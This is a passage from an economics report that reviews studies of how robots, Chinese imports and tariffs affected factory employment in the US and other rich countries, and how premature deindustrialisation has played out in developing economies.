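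Countries with more robots have not always lost more factory jobs. South Korea, Germany and Japan all have more robots per factory worker than the United States, but between 1998 and 2014 factory employment rose in South Korea and fell much less in Germany than in the United States. Japan is a weaker example, since its loss was smaller than the American one only when measured relative to working-age population.

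The number of robots a country already has is a poor guide to recent job losses, because changes in jobs depend on changes in the number of robots. Germany started with many robots, and its robots per worker doubled between 2000 and 2017, while they quadrupled in Europe as a whole, according to *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (2022). The same paper cites research by Adachi and co-authors, who found no fall in total employment from robots in Japan. However, comparisons with Japan are difficult because its statisticians changed what they count as a robot, so both the American and the German study leave out its figures.

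Robots also explain too little of the decline to determine how countries rank, so a country can easily have more robots and lose fewer factory jobs if it does better on everything else. The average German worker's area gained 4.6 robots per thousand workers. If each additional robot per thousand workers removed 0.47% of factory jobs, this increase would have removed 2.2%, while factory employment in those areas fell by 16.9%. Robots therefore account for roughly an eighth of the German decline, or about a sixth if calculated with employment rates. In the United States, a loss of 2.2 factory jobs per robot would total about 270,000 jobs, less than a tenth of the factory jobs lost between 2000 and 2007 alone.

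#### Ageing

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that ageing countries buy more robots because middle-aged production workers are scarce there. Germany bought robots partly because it was running out of workers to do the work. Robots were not the reason it avoided job losses, contrary to what a simple comparison suggests.

Ageing also makes the adjustment gentler. A plant whose welders are retiring can cut its workforce just by hiring fewer young people, which is what Dauth and colleagues observed. The factory jobs are still lost, and the same reduction in hiring would be more painful in a country with many young job seekers.

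#### Exports

A country that exports a lot can sell the extra output from robots abroad, even if its own households don't buy more. Dauth and colleagues found that the growth of German services came from areas exposed to robots in the car industry, which exports much of what it makes. They take this as a sign that the productivity effect is stronger where the market is larger. This evidence is indirect, since they did not test for differences between exporters and other firms.

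Germany and other early adopters of robots also make them. Exports of robot-related equipment per worker are more than six times as large in Germany, Finland and Sweden as in the United States. In the task model, these countries therefore get more of the new tasks that automation creates, many of them in factories.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates of the effect of American robots hardly changed when they controlled for exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea. They ran this check because the estimates could partly reflect foreign robots if German and Japanese exporters had used robots to take sales from American factories.

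Trade with China supports the same conclusion. Between 1994 and 2014, the average German area's net exports to China and Eastern Europe grew by about €1,000 per worker. In the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that Chinese imports reduced employment in the average area about 2.5 times as much as robots did. The difference in trade between the two countries could by itself outweigh any effect of robots.

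#### Labour institutions

Unions and dismissal rules are the most popular explanation for the German pattern, and there is some evidence for them. Dauth and colleagues found that displacement was concentrated in areas with weaker unions. Where unions were stronger, employers may have found it easier to agree on retraining, or harder to cut jobs. But these areas probably differ in other ways too, so the finding does not prove that unions were the cause.

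Even so, the institutions did not keep the number of German factory jobs from falling, and each robot removed nearly two of them. The institutions probably changed who bore the loss, by protecting people already in a plant at the expense of those who would have joined it later. This is much better than the American system for a 50-year-old assembler, but whether it is better for a school-leaver depends on whether the service job is as good as the factory job would have been.

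The effect of robots in South Korea is harder to assess because none of the research on areas or firms described here covers the country, although Graetz and Michaels's study included it. Robots could have removed jobs there even though factory employment rose, because it might have risen faster without them.

### Do the losses persist in newer data?

Most of the evidence ends before 2015. The American estimate depends heavily on the years included, as the table shows. All rows except the last come from Acemoglu and Restrepo.

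| Period | Effect of one more robot per thousand workers on the local employment rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1990–2007 | −0.39 |
| 2000–2007 | −0.59 |
| 1990–2014 | −0.25 |
| 2000–2014 | −0.34 |
| 2004–2016 | about zero or slightly positive |

The estimate falls from −0.39 to −0.25 when the data run to 2014, not because the method changed. Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2017 draft had already put the local loss at 5.6 jobs per robot, close to the six in the published paper. With the longer data, the local loss drops to about four jobs per robot and the national loss to 0.15 points. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that wages in the affected areas kept falling, which may have led employers to hire back some of the workers.

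The last row is from Altindag, Taha and colleagues' *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026). They mainly study applications for disability benefits, but they also estimate the effect of robots on employment in 557 commuting zones, again using European robots as an instrument. Their margin of error rules out a fall in employment of more than about 0.02 points. Among people aged 55 to 64, the employment rate rose by about 0.28 points for each additional robot per thousand workers.

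The effect in their sample also changed over time, from negative in the early years, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's study, to close to zero around 2010 and positive afterwards. Altindag and colleagues note that firms tend to restructure around recessions, so the losses may have come in a burst and then stopped.

Another possible explanation is the car industry's recovery. The industry installed 81% of the new American robots between 2004 and 2016, so the study mostly compares car-making areas with the rest of the country. American car production collapsed in 2008 and 2009 and then recovered strongly. If that recovery led car towns to hire again after 2010, the estimated effect of robots would include those jobs. Altindag and colleagues ran several checks for this, but the ones they describe concern disability applications, not employment.

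The same doubt applies to the earlier, more pessimistic results, the largest of which is for 2000–2007. Acemoglu and Restrepo take the car industry's rising value added as a sign that demand was not falling, but Houseman's figures show that car makers produced fewer vehicles in those years and moved work to Mexico and Canada. Some of the job losses that the method attributes to robots may have come from moving work abroad.

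Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates barely change when they control for imports from Mexico, and robots outside the car industry had a similar effect to those in car plants. These are good replies to the criticism, so the negative effect before 2007 is probably real, though perhaps smaller than −0.39. The positive effect after 2010 isn't supported by a similar separate estimate for industries other than cars, so it is safer to read the newer result as no clear loss than as a gain.

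The German results have changed less. Dauth and colleagues reported two lost factory jobs per robot in the 2018 version of their paper and 1.7 to 2 in the 2021 version, with no fall in total employment in either. The pattern is the same when the data end in 2007.

Bontadini, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between factories and services for other kinds of automation. Their paper, *Exposure to Digital Automation and Jobs in Global Value Chains*, covers nine families of digital technology across many countries. In manufacturing, exposure to these technologies was correlated with higher productivity, which reduces the number of workers needed for a given output. In services, it was correlated with growing markets. Across all countries combined, the effects of productivity and demand on jobs mostly offset each other. The paper is a preliminary draft, and these correlations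 do not show that the technologies caused the changes.

Acemoglu and Restrepo used two scenarios from a 2015 Boston Consulting Group report to project how robots would affect American employment by 2025. If the world's stock of robots quadrupled, the United States would have 5.25 more robots per thousand workers and an employment rate one percentage point lower. If the stock slightly less than tripled, the rate would be 0.6 points lower.

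The world's stock of industrial robots more than tripled, from about 1.5 million in the middle of the 2010s to 5 million in 2025. But American factories bought far fewer than the faster scenario assumed. Even ten years at the 2025 rate of about 38,500 a year would add 385,000 robots, or about 3.2 per thousand workers by Acemoglu and Restrepo's conversion, before subtracting the ones that firms scrapped. Their national estimate for 1990–2007 implies a loss of about 0.6 points from that increase, and the estimate for 1990–2014 implies about 0.5. If the effect has been close to zero since 2010, as Altindag and colleagues' results suggest, most of that loss did not happen.

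## What imports from low-wage countries have done to factory jobs

Chinese imports account for 16% to 55% of the factory jobs that the United States lost between 2000 and 2007, depending on the estimate, while robots account for less than a tenth. Economists largely agree on which places and industries imports hit hardest, but they disagree about how many factory jobs imports eliminated nationwide and how many jobs the same trade created elsewhere.

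### What economists expected in the 1990s

Economists argued in the 1990s about whether trade with poor countries was hurting less educated workers in rich ones. Adrian Wood argued in *North-South Trade, Employment and Inequality* (1994) that this trade had greatly reduced the demand for unskilled labour. Paul Krugman thought that rich countries bought too little from poor ones for the effect to be large. In *Are Your Wages Set in Beijing?* (1995), Richard Freeman accepted that trade had done some harm but doubted that it was the main cause of these workers' problems.

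The figures of the time supported Krugman's view. In 1991 low-income countries supplied only 9% of American manufactured imports, as Autor, Dorn and Hanson note in *The China Syndrome* (2013), and Chinese goods made up 0.6% of American spending on goods. Most economists concluded that technology was the main cause of the trouble. In their survey *The China Shock* (2016), Autor, Dorn and Hanson recall that economists thought trade had a modest effect at best.

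Theory also suggested that any harm would be mild and widely shared. If people change jobs and towns easily, a furniture worker in North Carolina who loses her job to imports soon finds another, and the extra competition for work slightly lowers the pay of less educated people everywhere without leaving any town without jobs.

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001. US imports from China, in 2007 dollars, rose from $26 billion in 1991 to $122 billion in 2000 and $330 billion in 2007, when US exports to China were only $57 billion. By 2007 China supplied over 40% of US imports of luggage, toys, and rubber and plastic footwear, and over 30% in 28 other industries, including clothing and furniture. Over roughly the same 16 years, the share of working-age Americans with a factory job fell from 12.6% to 8.4%.

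The surge came mostly from changes inside China. More than 150 million people moved from the countryside to the cities, and Chinese firms gained access to foreign technology, equipment and investors. Economists call the surge the China trade shock and treat it as something close to an experiment, because American demand did not cause it and it hit some American industries very hard while barely touching others.

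### How imports remove factory jobs

Imports remove jobs directly when customers switch from an American product to a cheaper foreign one. Much of the loss happens at other businesses. A furniture plant that closes also stops buying timber, glue and packaging, so its suppliers cut jobs. Some suppliers aren't factories. The American iron ore industry, for example, sells 83% of its output to manufacturers, most of it to steelworks (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016, *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*). Laid-off workers also spend less in local shops and restaurants, which then cut jobs too.

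Offshoring, in which a company moves part of its production abroad, removes jobs in a different way, since the company itself may benefit greatly while its American plant shrinks or closes. The goods it now makes in China, or buys from a supplier there, count as imports in the trade statistics, just like a Chinese rival's goods.

Workers and money moving into growing industries can make up for these losses, as can China spending its export earnings on American goods. In Autor and colleagues' model, balanced trade would leave the number of people making traded goods unchanged, because export industries would hire as many workers as import-competing ones laid off. But trade was far from balanced in the 2000s, when China ran an average surplus of 5% of its GDP and the United States ran an average deficit of 5% of its own.

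### Comparing American areas

*The China Syndrome* used the exposure measure described earlier, but with growth in Chinese imports per worker instead of robots. It covered 722 commuting zones and 397 manufacturing industries over two periods, 1990–2000 and 2000–2007, and used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries as the instrument.

An extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade lowered the share of working-age people in factory jobs by 0.596 percentage points. Between 2000 and 2007, the number of factory jobs fell by about 4.5 percentage points more in an area at the 75th percentile of exposure to imports than in one at the 25th.

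Autor and colleagues then worked out what this would mean for the country:

| | 1990–2000 | 2000–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in Chinese imports per worker over the period | $1,140 | $1,839 |
| Implied fall in factory jobs, in points of the working-age population | 0.68 | 1.10 |
| Actual fall | 2.07 | 2.00 |
| Share explained | 33% | 55% |
| Share explained, counting only growth that began in China | 16% | 26% |

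The last row gives the most useful estimate because it tries to exclude import growth that came from American demand, for instance when shoppers wanted more mobile phones. Such imports need not reduce American employment. Autor and colleagues estimate that changes in Chinese supply accounted for 48% of the variation in import growth, and they scale their figures down accordingly. They arrive at 548,000 factory jobs lost in the 1990s and 982,000 between 2000 and 2007, or 1.53 million in all. With the corrected margin of error from Adão and colleagues, the total could be between about 0.9 and 2.6 million.

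Sources often pair a share of factory job losses with a job count that doesn't match it. Equitable Growth (2025), a Washington research group, attributes a quarter of the factory jobs lost between 2000 and 2007 to the China shock and puts that loss at 1.5 to 2 million. But factories lost 3.4 million jobs in those years, and a quarter of that is only 850,000. The larger figures fit longer periods, or counts that include jobs outside factories.

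The result holds up well under the obvious checks. Over the 1970s and 1980s taken together, areas that later faced Chinese competition did not lose factory jobs faster than others. Leaving out clothing, footwear and textiles, where China dominates world trade, reduces the effect only from −0.60 to −0.51, and leaving out computers increases it to −0.68. Autor and colleagues can't fully rule out that automation in rich countries weakened labour-intensive industries and so let the imports in. They think this unlikely because so much of the growth in Chinese exports had causes within China. From 1998 to 2007, total factor productivity grew by about 8% a year in Chinese factories, against 3.9% in American ones.

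### The end of the tariff threat

*The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (Pierce and Schott 2016) reaches a similar result using a quite different comparison. It studies a change in American law that left tariffs on Chinese goods unchanged.

Since 1980 the United States had charged its ordinary low tariffs on Chinese imports, but only under a waiver that had to be renewed every year. Without it, the average tariff would have jumped from 4% to 37%, a rate dating back to the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930. The House of Representatives voted every year from 1990 to 2001 on revoking the waiver and passed the measure three times, but the Senate stopped it. A representative of the toy company Mattel told Congress that revocation was perhaps unlikely but would be catastrophic, since toys would face a 70% tariff. In October 2000 Congress made the low rates permanent.

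A company that moves production to China can't get back what it spends on a plant, training or finding suppliers, so the threat of a sudden tariff is a reason to wait. Once the threat was gone, companies stopped waiting. A congressional commission counted more than eighty that announced moves to China between October 2000 and April 2001.

The threat was larger for some industries than for others, so Pierce and Schott compared employment before and after 2001 in industries with large and small gaps between the two tariff rates. An industry with a large gap (40 points) lost about 8% more of its jobs than one with a small gap (23 points). The gap had no significant relation to employment before 2001, or in the European Union, which had given China permanent low tariffs in 1980. This is strong evidence that the cause was not a worldwide change in technology or taste, which should have affected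 the same industries in Europe.

Pierce and Schott also found direct signs of offshoring. In the affected industries, foreign-owned firms in China exported more to the United States, and more American and Chinese firms traded with their own affiliates. Their method gives no national total of jobs lost, because it only compares industries with one another, and an industry with no gap may have lost jobs too.

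The job losses in these two studies should not be added together, because both methods seem to measure the effects of the same event. Feenstra, Ma and Xu (2019), in *US Exports and Employment*, combined the tariff gap with the instrument from *The China Syndrome* and found that the estimated losses hardly changed.

### From half a million jobs to 2.4 million

| Study | Years | What it counts | Jobs lost |
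|---|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues | 1990–2007 | factory jobs, scaled up from areas | 1.53 million |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | 1999–2011 | factory jobs, direct competition only | 560,000 |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | 1999–2011 | factory jobs, with losses passed on between industries | 985,000 |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | 1999–2011 | all jobs, with losses passed on between industries | 1.98 million |
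| Acemoglu and colleagues | 1999–2011 | all jobs, scaled up from areas | 2.4 million |
| Caliendo and colleagues | 2000–2007 | factory jobs, from a model of the whole economy | 550,000 |

About half of the 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs that newspapers often report as lost to import competition were outside manufacturing. Acemoglu and colleagues compared 392 manufacturing industries and then added the effects on their direct and indirect suppliers. Their figures imply that for every 100 jobs that disappeared through direct competition, about 76 more disappeared in other factories and 178 outside manufacturing. The estimated 985,000 factory jobs lost in total are only 17% of the 5.8 million that American manufacturing lost between 1999 and 2011, a period that includes the 2008–2009 recession.

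The estimates differ most for 2000 to 2007. Autor and colleagues estimate 982,000 lost factory jobs, while Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019), in *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics*, estimate 550,000, or 16% of the decline. The gap is surprising because both start from the same surge of imports. Caliendo and colleagues took the import growth that the 2013 method attributes to China, calculated how much Chinese productivity must have risen in each industry to produce it, and ran a model of 38 countries and 50 US states with and without that rise.

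The model roughly reproduces the differences between regions that Autor and colleagues found, and adds the part of the effect that all regions share. Some factories gain from cheaper Chinese parts, and food makers lose very little. People who leave one industry gradually find work in others, though moving is difficult. Construction gains about 50,000 jobs. The same local gaps are therefore consistent with a smaller national loss, as in the example of the two towns.

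Acemoglu and colleagues have evidence against a quick adjustment of this kind. If workers had moved smoothly, industries that don't compete with China should have grown in the hardest-hit areas. The researchers found no sign of that growth up to 2011. The two findings could both be right, because Caliendo and colleagues calculate where the economy eventually settles, and a decade may be too short to get there. But the model's total depends on how it is built. *The Impact of Trade on Labor Market Dynamics*, the 2015 draft, put the loss at about a million jobs, nearly twice the published figure.

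A defensible estimate is that imports eliminated roughly 550,000 to 980,000 factory jobs from 2000 to 2007, or between a sixth and three-tenths of the 3.4 million that disappeared. That is a large effect for a single cause, but most of the decline had other causes.

### Jobs from exports

Critics of this research point out that it mostly counts imports. American goods exports more than doubled in real terms between 1991 and 2011, and producing them required workers. Feenstra and colleagues repeated the industry comparison with exports to all countries included, and found that trade added a net 497,000 jobs between 1991 and 1999 and removed 117,000 between 1999 and 2011. When they compared areas instead, the gain in the 1990s was 379,000 and the later loss was 447,000.

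These results change the view of the 1990s more than of the 2000s. Even by this count, trade reduced employment on net in the years when factory jobs collapsed. The effect of exports is also harder to measure, because nothing comparable to China's reforms suddenly raised foreign demand for American goods, and an industry may export more because it has found a way to produce with fewer workers. Feenstra and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that the new jobs were often in different places from the lost ones.

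The estimated net effect of trade on jobs also depends on which imports are counted. Feenstra and Sasahara (2017) estimate in *The 'China Shock', Exports and U.S. Employment* that Chinese imports eliminated 2.0 million jobs between 1995 and 2011, and that goods exports to the whole world added 1.7 million more than that. But this compares exports to every country with imports from one. When they count goods imports from all countries, trade in goods reduces the demand for labour. Only the growth of service exports, such as software and banking, makes the total positive, and those exports do little for workers at a closed furniture plant.

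### Cheaper inputs

Many Chinese imports are parts and materials, and firms that buy them can lower their prices and hire more workers. In *Re-examining the Effects of Trading with China on Local Labor Markets*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2018) conclude that this benefit outweighs the losses, so that trade with China raised local employment and real wages overall. SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies the Chinese economy, summarises the result as a net employment gain of 1.27% a year.

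That figure is hard to accept as a national total. American employment grew by only 0.9% a year between 2000 and 2007, so if the figure were right, employment would have shrunk without Chinese trade. A positive effect is more believable, but it doesn't help factory workers much, since Wang and colleagues find that the gains came mainly outside manufacturing.

In *Trade Liberalization and Labor-Market Gains*, Pierce, Schott and Tello-Trillo (2023) found the same split in workers' earnings. People outside manufacturing tended to gain, relative to others, when their area's suppliers faced Chinese competition, while factory workers did worse once the study took supply chains into account. They suggest this is because linked factories tend to go abroad together. If clothing makers move to Asia, the cloth mills that supplied them soon lose their customers. A hospital, by contrast, can buy cheaper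 Chinese equipment but has to stay near its patients.

### Plants that stopped being factories

The statistics classify each workplace by its main activity, so a plant that gives up assembly but keeps its designers, managers and warehouse no longer counts as manufacturing, and neither do its remaining staff. *The China Shock Revisited* (Bloom, Handley and colleagues, 2024) used confidential census records to follow individual workplaces from 1997 to 2007. About 40% of the factory jobs lost to Chinese imports were in plants that stayed open and switched to research, management or wholesale trade.

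Firms going out of business, net of new ones, account for two-thirds of the whole fall in factory jobs in that decade but only a quarter of the part due to China. Most of the China-related loss was in companies that were adding service jobs while they cut manufacturing ones. This pattern fits offshoring, as when a company designs its products in California and has them assembled in Asia. Bloom and colleagues also thought that offshoring lay behind the losses in an earlier draft, *The Impact of Chinese Trade on U.S. Employment* (2019).

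Bloom and colleagues find that new service jobs made up for the lost factory jobs on average, but Autor and colleagues and Acemoglu and colleagues do not. Bloom and colleagues attribute the difference to using the newer industry classification, measuring imports against the size of the domestic market instead of the number of workers, and avoiding 2000 as a starting year. They don't consider either set of choices wrong. It is a little worrying that such technical decisions can determine whether a study finds that the China shock reduced total employment. The finding that manufacturing lost jobs does not depend on these choices.

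The effects also varied by region. Switching happened almost entirely in areas with many college graduates, such as the big cities and much of the West Coast, where service gains clearly exceeded factory losses. In areas with fewer graduates and many factories, mainly in the South and Midwest, new service jobs barely covered the losses. A plant that switches from assembly to research keeps its engineers, but for an assembler without a degree, the switch is probably not very different from a closure.

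### Why other rich countries lost less

China's exports to every rich country rose sharply, but the United States sold unusually little to China in return. The table uses trade figures from Autor and colleagues. The eight other countries are Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland.

| Trade with China, billions of 2007 dollars | United States | Eight other rich countries |
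|---|---|---|
| Rise in imports, 1991–2007 | 304 | 235 |
| Rise in exports, 1992–2007 | 47 | 170 |
| Extra exports per extra dollar of imports | $0.16 | $0.73 |

Factories in Germany and Japan made much of the machinery that China needed to industrialise. American factories made less of it, so most of the export jobs that might have offset the losses from imports went to other countries.

In Germany, imports from China and Eastern Europe reduced employment in the regions that competed with them, but regions that specialised in exports gained strongly, according to a 2014 study by Dauth, Findeisen and Suedekum that Feenstra and colleagues describe. Almost all of this came from trade with Eastern Europe rather than China. Germany already imported many of its clothes and toys before China's rise, so Chinese goods partly replaced other foreign goods.

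Japan differs most from the United States. Mina Taniguchi found in 2019 that Japanese areas more exposed to Chinese imports gained factory jobs relative to others, because many of those imports were parts that Japanese factories assembled into finished products. Britain is more like the United States. It had a large trade deficit, and a 2017 study by Foliano and Riley links a sizeable part of its fall in factory employment to Chinese competition.

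The decline that surplus countries share with the United States is therefore compatible with an extra American loss that came from trade.

### Imports and robots side by side

Chinese imports removed several times as many American factory jobs as industrial robots did in roughly the same years. The calculation for imports, from 1990 to 2007, multiplies the average number of working-age adults by the growth in imports per worker (in thousands of dollars), the effect of each $1,000, and the 48% that came from Chinese supply:

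*1990–2000: 168.2 million × 1.14 × 0.596% × 0.48 = 548,000*

*2000–2007: 186.5 million × 1.84 × 0.596% × 0.48 = 982,000*

The comparable estimate for robots, from the previous section, is about 270,000 factory jobs lost between 1993 and 2007 (120,000 robots, at just over two jobs per robot).

On these figures, imports eliminated five to six times as many factory jobs as robots did. Both numbers come from comparing areas and share the weakness of that method. But even the lowest estimate for imports, 550,000 jobs over seven years in Caliendo and colleagues' model, is twice the number that robots eliminated in fourteen years. The gap is smaller for jobs of all kinds, where Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that imports eliminated about 2.5 times as many jobs as robots.

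Little of this is double counting, because robots and Chinese goods mostly went into different industries. But robots are only one kind of automation. Autor and colleagues also measured the share of jobs in each area that were routine, such as repetitive assembly or bookkeeping, and could be taken over by machines or software. For each additional percentage point of such jobs at the start of a decade, the proportion of working-age people in factory jobs fell by a further 0.25 points, apart from the effect of imports. This suggests that robot counts miss a good deal of automation, though the estimate can't be turned into a national total.

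Trade can also cause automation. Pierce and Schott found that plants that survived the end of the tariff threat began using more equipment per worker. Some had probably switched to products that need less labour. Others may have bought labour-saving machines to compete, an effect that Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen have studied in Europe.

When import competition leads a plant to automate, it makes no sense to divide the job losses between the two causes. Suppose a plant with 100 workers faces a Chinese rival, buys machines and keeps 60 people. It would not have bought the machines without the rival, so a study of trade would attribute the 40 lost jobs to imports. A study of automation would attribute the same 40 to the machines. Adding the two results would count each lost job twice.

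Fort, Pierce and Schott (2018), in *New Perspectives on the Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, find evidence in firm and plant records that both trade and technology contributed to the decline, but stress how difficult it is to estimate the total effect of either. Houseman concludes that trade contributed significantly to the collapse of the 2000s and that there is little evidence that automation caused it. The speed of the fall supports her conclusion, since machines spread gradually while a single vote ended the tariff threat. The argument that automation was not the cause is much weaker for the slower declines before 2000 and after 2010.

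### Have tariffs brought the jobs back?

Even if imports removed factory jobs, tariffs may not restore them. A tariff helps the industry it protects, but it also raises costs for every factory that uses the protected product, and other countries may retaliate.

Tariffs can be costly for firms that use imported parts. A workshop that sells a table for $100 and spends $60 on materials and services has $40 left for wages and profit. If $20 of the $60 goes on imported parts, a 25% tariff adds $5 to its costs, which is an eighth of that $40.

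In 2018 and 2019 the United States put new tariffs on steel, aluminium, washing machines and most Chinese goods. Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce, economists at the Federal Reserve, compared industries to measure separately how protection, more expensive inputs and foreign retaliation affected employment. Protection added a few factory jobs, but the other two removed more, so the industries most exposed to the tariffs lost employment relative to the rest. Pierce and colleagues list other studies, of the trade war and of earlier anti-dumping duties, that also found effects on the industries that use the taxed goods.

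Autor, Beck, Dorn and Hanson similarly found in *Help for the Heartland?* (2024) that the tariffs had no clear effect on employment in the areas whose industries they protected. Retaliatory tariffs reduced employment, mainly in farming, and federal payments to farmers made up for only part of the loss.

The far broader tariffs of April 2025 are too recent for a study of the same quality. Factory employment kept falling for eight months after they began, reaching its low in December 2025, and the small gain since then is partly in doubt. Chinn's *So Much for the Manufacturing Employment Renaissance* (2026) plots the Bureau of Labor Statistics' preliminary correction to the payroll figures against the months since the tariffs began, and reports that Goldman Sachs expects the final correction to be smaller.

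Payroll figures show that factory jobs did not return quickly in large numbers after the tariffs. They can't show how much the tariffs changed employment, because interest rates, the dollar and demand for equipment were all changing at the same time.

Pierce and Schott's work suggests one reason such a return is unlikely. Companies moved to China once they could be sure that tariffs would stay low. To move back, they would need to be just as sure that tariffs will stay high for the decades a new plant takes to pay for itself, and they can't be if governments change tariffs often. A plant built in America today would also use far more machinery than one that closed in 2003, so it would need fewer workers to produce the same output.

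### Cars and machinery

The China trade shock came mainly from labour-intensive goods and, later, electronics. China's newer exports compete with the industries that Germany, Japan and South Korea relied on as clothing and furniture production moved abroad. China overtook Japan as the largest car exporter in 2023, and its goods trade surplus passed $1 trillion in 2025.

This could reverse the pattern of the 2000s. Germany was hurt less then because it sold machines and cars to China, which didn't yet make good ones. If China now makes its own, German factories lose customers there and face a new competitor everywhere else. American car plants face less risk at home, where high tariffs keep Chinese cars out, but they can also lose sales in other countries. Growing exports to China reduced the damage from the first shock in several rich countries, but they would help much less in a second.

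Low wages are also a smaller part of the explanation this time. Chinese car factories installed 78,900 industrial robots in 2025, almost six times as many as American ones. If a German plant closes because it can't match the price of a car that robots welded in China, a study like *The China Syndrome* will attribute the lost jobs to imports, even though automation in China helped make the car cheap.

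## Factory jobs in middle-income and poorer countries

China's exports also compete with factories in countries much poorer than Germany or Japan. In many of those countries, manufacturing's share of employment started falling decades ago, long before Chinese cars arrived. The decline began at lower incomes than it did in countries that industrialised earlier.

### What makes deindustrialisation premature

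Deindustrialisation is premature when manufacturing's share of employment starts to fall at a lower income per person, and from a lower peak, than it did in the countries that industrialised earlier. A country can meet this definition while its factories are still adding jobs, as long as employment elsewhere in the economy grows faster. Meeting the definition doesn't necessarily mean that something has gone wrong.

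Economists worry about the decline of factory jobs in middle-income and poorer countries because factories once gave many people with little schooling more productive work than farming. The working paper *Premature Deindustrialization* (Rodrik, 2015) describes two ways factories made poor countries richer. Workers who moved from farms to factories produced much more. Productivity in registered factories also tends to catch up with rich-country levels, even where policies and institutions are poor.

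Few services are both productive and open to workers with little schooling. Software and finance are productive but mostly hire highly educated people. Shops and food stalls will hire almost anyone, but they sell only to local customers and so can't grow much faster than local incomes. Rodrik also hypothesizes that the lack of a factory workforce weakens democracy, since unions and workers' parties used to bargain with the elite on behalf of large numbers of people.

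The historical record fits the economic argument. Felipe, Mehta and Rhee (2019), in *Manufacturing matters…but it's the jobs that count*, found that every rich economy that doesn't depend on oil once had at least 18% of its workers in factories, often before it was rich. Haraguchi, Cheng and Smeets (2016), in *The importance of manufacturing in economic development*, identified developing countries of more than a million people whose economies had grown by at least 7% a year for 25 years. They found eight cases mostly before 1990 and eight mostly after, and manufacturing was the fastest-growing sector in six of the eight in each period. But both studies start with countries that succeeded, so they leave out those that built factories and stayed poor. A country with a capable government might also get rich and acquire factories without one causing the other.

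### Earlier and lower peaks

Rodrik (2016), in *Premature deindustrialization*, used data on 42 rich and developing countries from around 1950 to the early 2010s. He assumed that the share of workers in factories follows a hump as income rises:

*factory share = b × ln(income) − c × (ln income)² + population terms + a constant for each country*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and income is GDP per person in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries. The hump peaks where ln(income) equals b ÷ 2c. Rodrik let b and c take different values before and after 1990 to see whether the peak moved.

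| | Before 1990 | After 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak share of employment | 21.5% | 18.9% |
| Income at that peak | $11,048 | $4,273 |
| Peak share of GDP at constant prices | 27.9% | 24.1% |
| Income at that peak | $47,099 | $20,537 |

After 1990, manufacturing's share of employment peaked at an income level about 40% of the one at which it had peaked earlier. The margins of error for the two employment peaks ($8,785 to $14,017 for the earlier period and $3,831 to $4,735 after 1990) don't overlap, but those for the output peaks overlap a lot. The evidence for premature deindustrialisation is therefore much stronger for jobs than for output.

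The estimate of income at the peak is less reliable than the finding that the peak moved. Before 1990, b is 0.326 and c is about 0.0175, which puts the peak near $11,000. Rounding c to 0.018, as the published table does, lowers it to under $8,600. Rodrik also concedes that 1990 is a somewhat arbitrary dividing line, which he chose because it leaves plenty of data on both sides and because globalisation sped up around then.

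A second calculation compares countries' factory share of employment after 2000 with the share that their income and population would have implied in the 1950s. On average, the later share is 10.5 to 11.7 percentage points lower, depending on the sample, but the gap varies greatly by region.

| Change by 2000–2012 not explained by income or population, in percentage points | Share of employment | Share of GDP at constant prices |
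|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | −9.6 | +2.1 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Latin America | −13.1 | −10.1 |
| Asia | +0.4 (not distinguishable from zero) | +4.4 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa without Mauritius | −3.5 | −4.2 |

The African figures start in the 1960s because earlier data don't exist. Rodrik leaves out Mauritius, a successful exporter of manufactured goods, and including that one country changes the African result.

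Asia escaped the decline in manufacturing. Countries that mainly exported manufactures escaped it in output but not in employment. In the 16 countries where manufactures made up more than 75% of exports, manufacturing kept its real share of GDP, but its share of employment fell by 8.9 percentage points. In the other 26 countries, the employment share fell by 12.0 points and the output share by 12.3. In a broader dataset that starts in 1970, the two groups had practically the same job losses.

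People with the least schooling bore nearly all of the decline. Rodrik used a separate database that covers 40 mostly European countries from 1995 to 2009 and sorts workers into three levels of skill. Manufacturing's share of low-skill employment fell by 4 percentage points, while its share of medium-skill employment barely fell and its share of high-skill employment rose slightly. The sample is a poor guide to Africa or Latin America, but it includes Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Turkey.

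### Falling world prices

The productivity argument set out earlier says that factories shed workers when their productivity grows quickly, because goods get cheaper and people don't buy enough more of them. Rodrik argues that this can't be what happened in most developing countries. Their factories are too small a part of the world market to affect the price of goods, so they take the world price as given. A Ghanaian shoemaker who becomes more productive can sell more shoes at the same price and has every reason to hire. In his model of such a country, up to a positive multiplier,

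*change in the factory share of employment = factories' productivity advantage − fall in the relative price of goods*

If productivity grows 3% a year faster in a country's factories than in the rest of its economy, and world prices of manufactured goods fall by 2% a year relative to other prices, factories gain workers. With the same productivity growth, factories lose workers if those prices fall by 4% a year.

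Rodrik thinks the second case is roughly what happened in Latin America and much of Africa. Governments there had built up factories behind high tariffs in the 1950s and 1960s, then opened to trade in the 1980s and early 1990s. This exposed the factories to prices that technical progress in rich countries, and later China, kept pushing down. He calls this "importing" deindustrialisation. In the model, fast productivity growth in the factories of an economy that trades little lowers their share of jobs but raises their real share of output, while a fall in world prices lowers both. Both fell in Latin America, which is evidence against domestic productivity growth as the cause.

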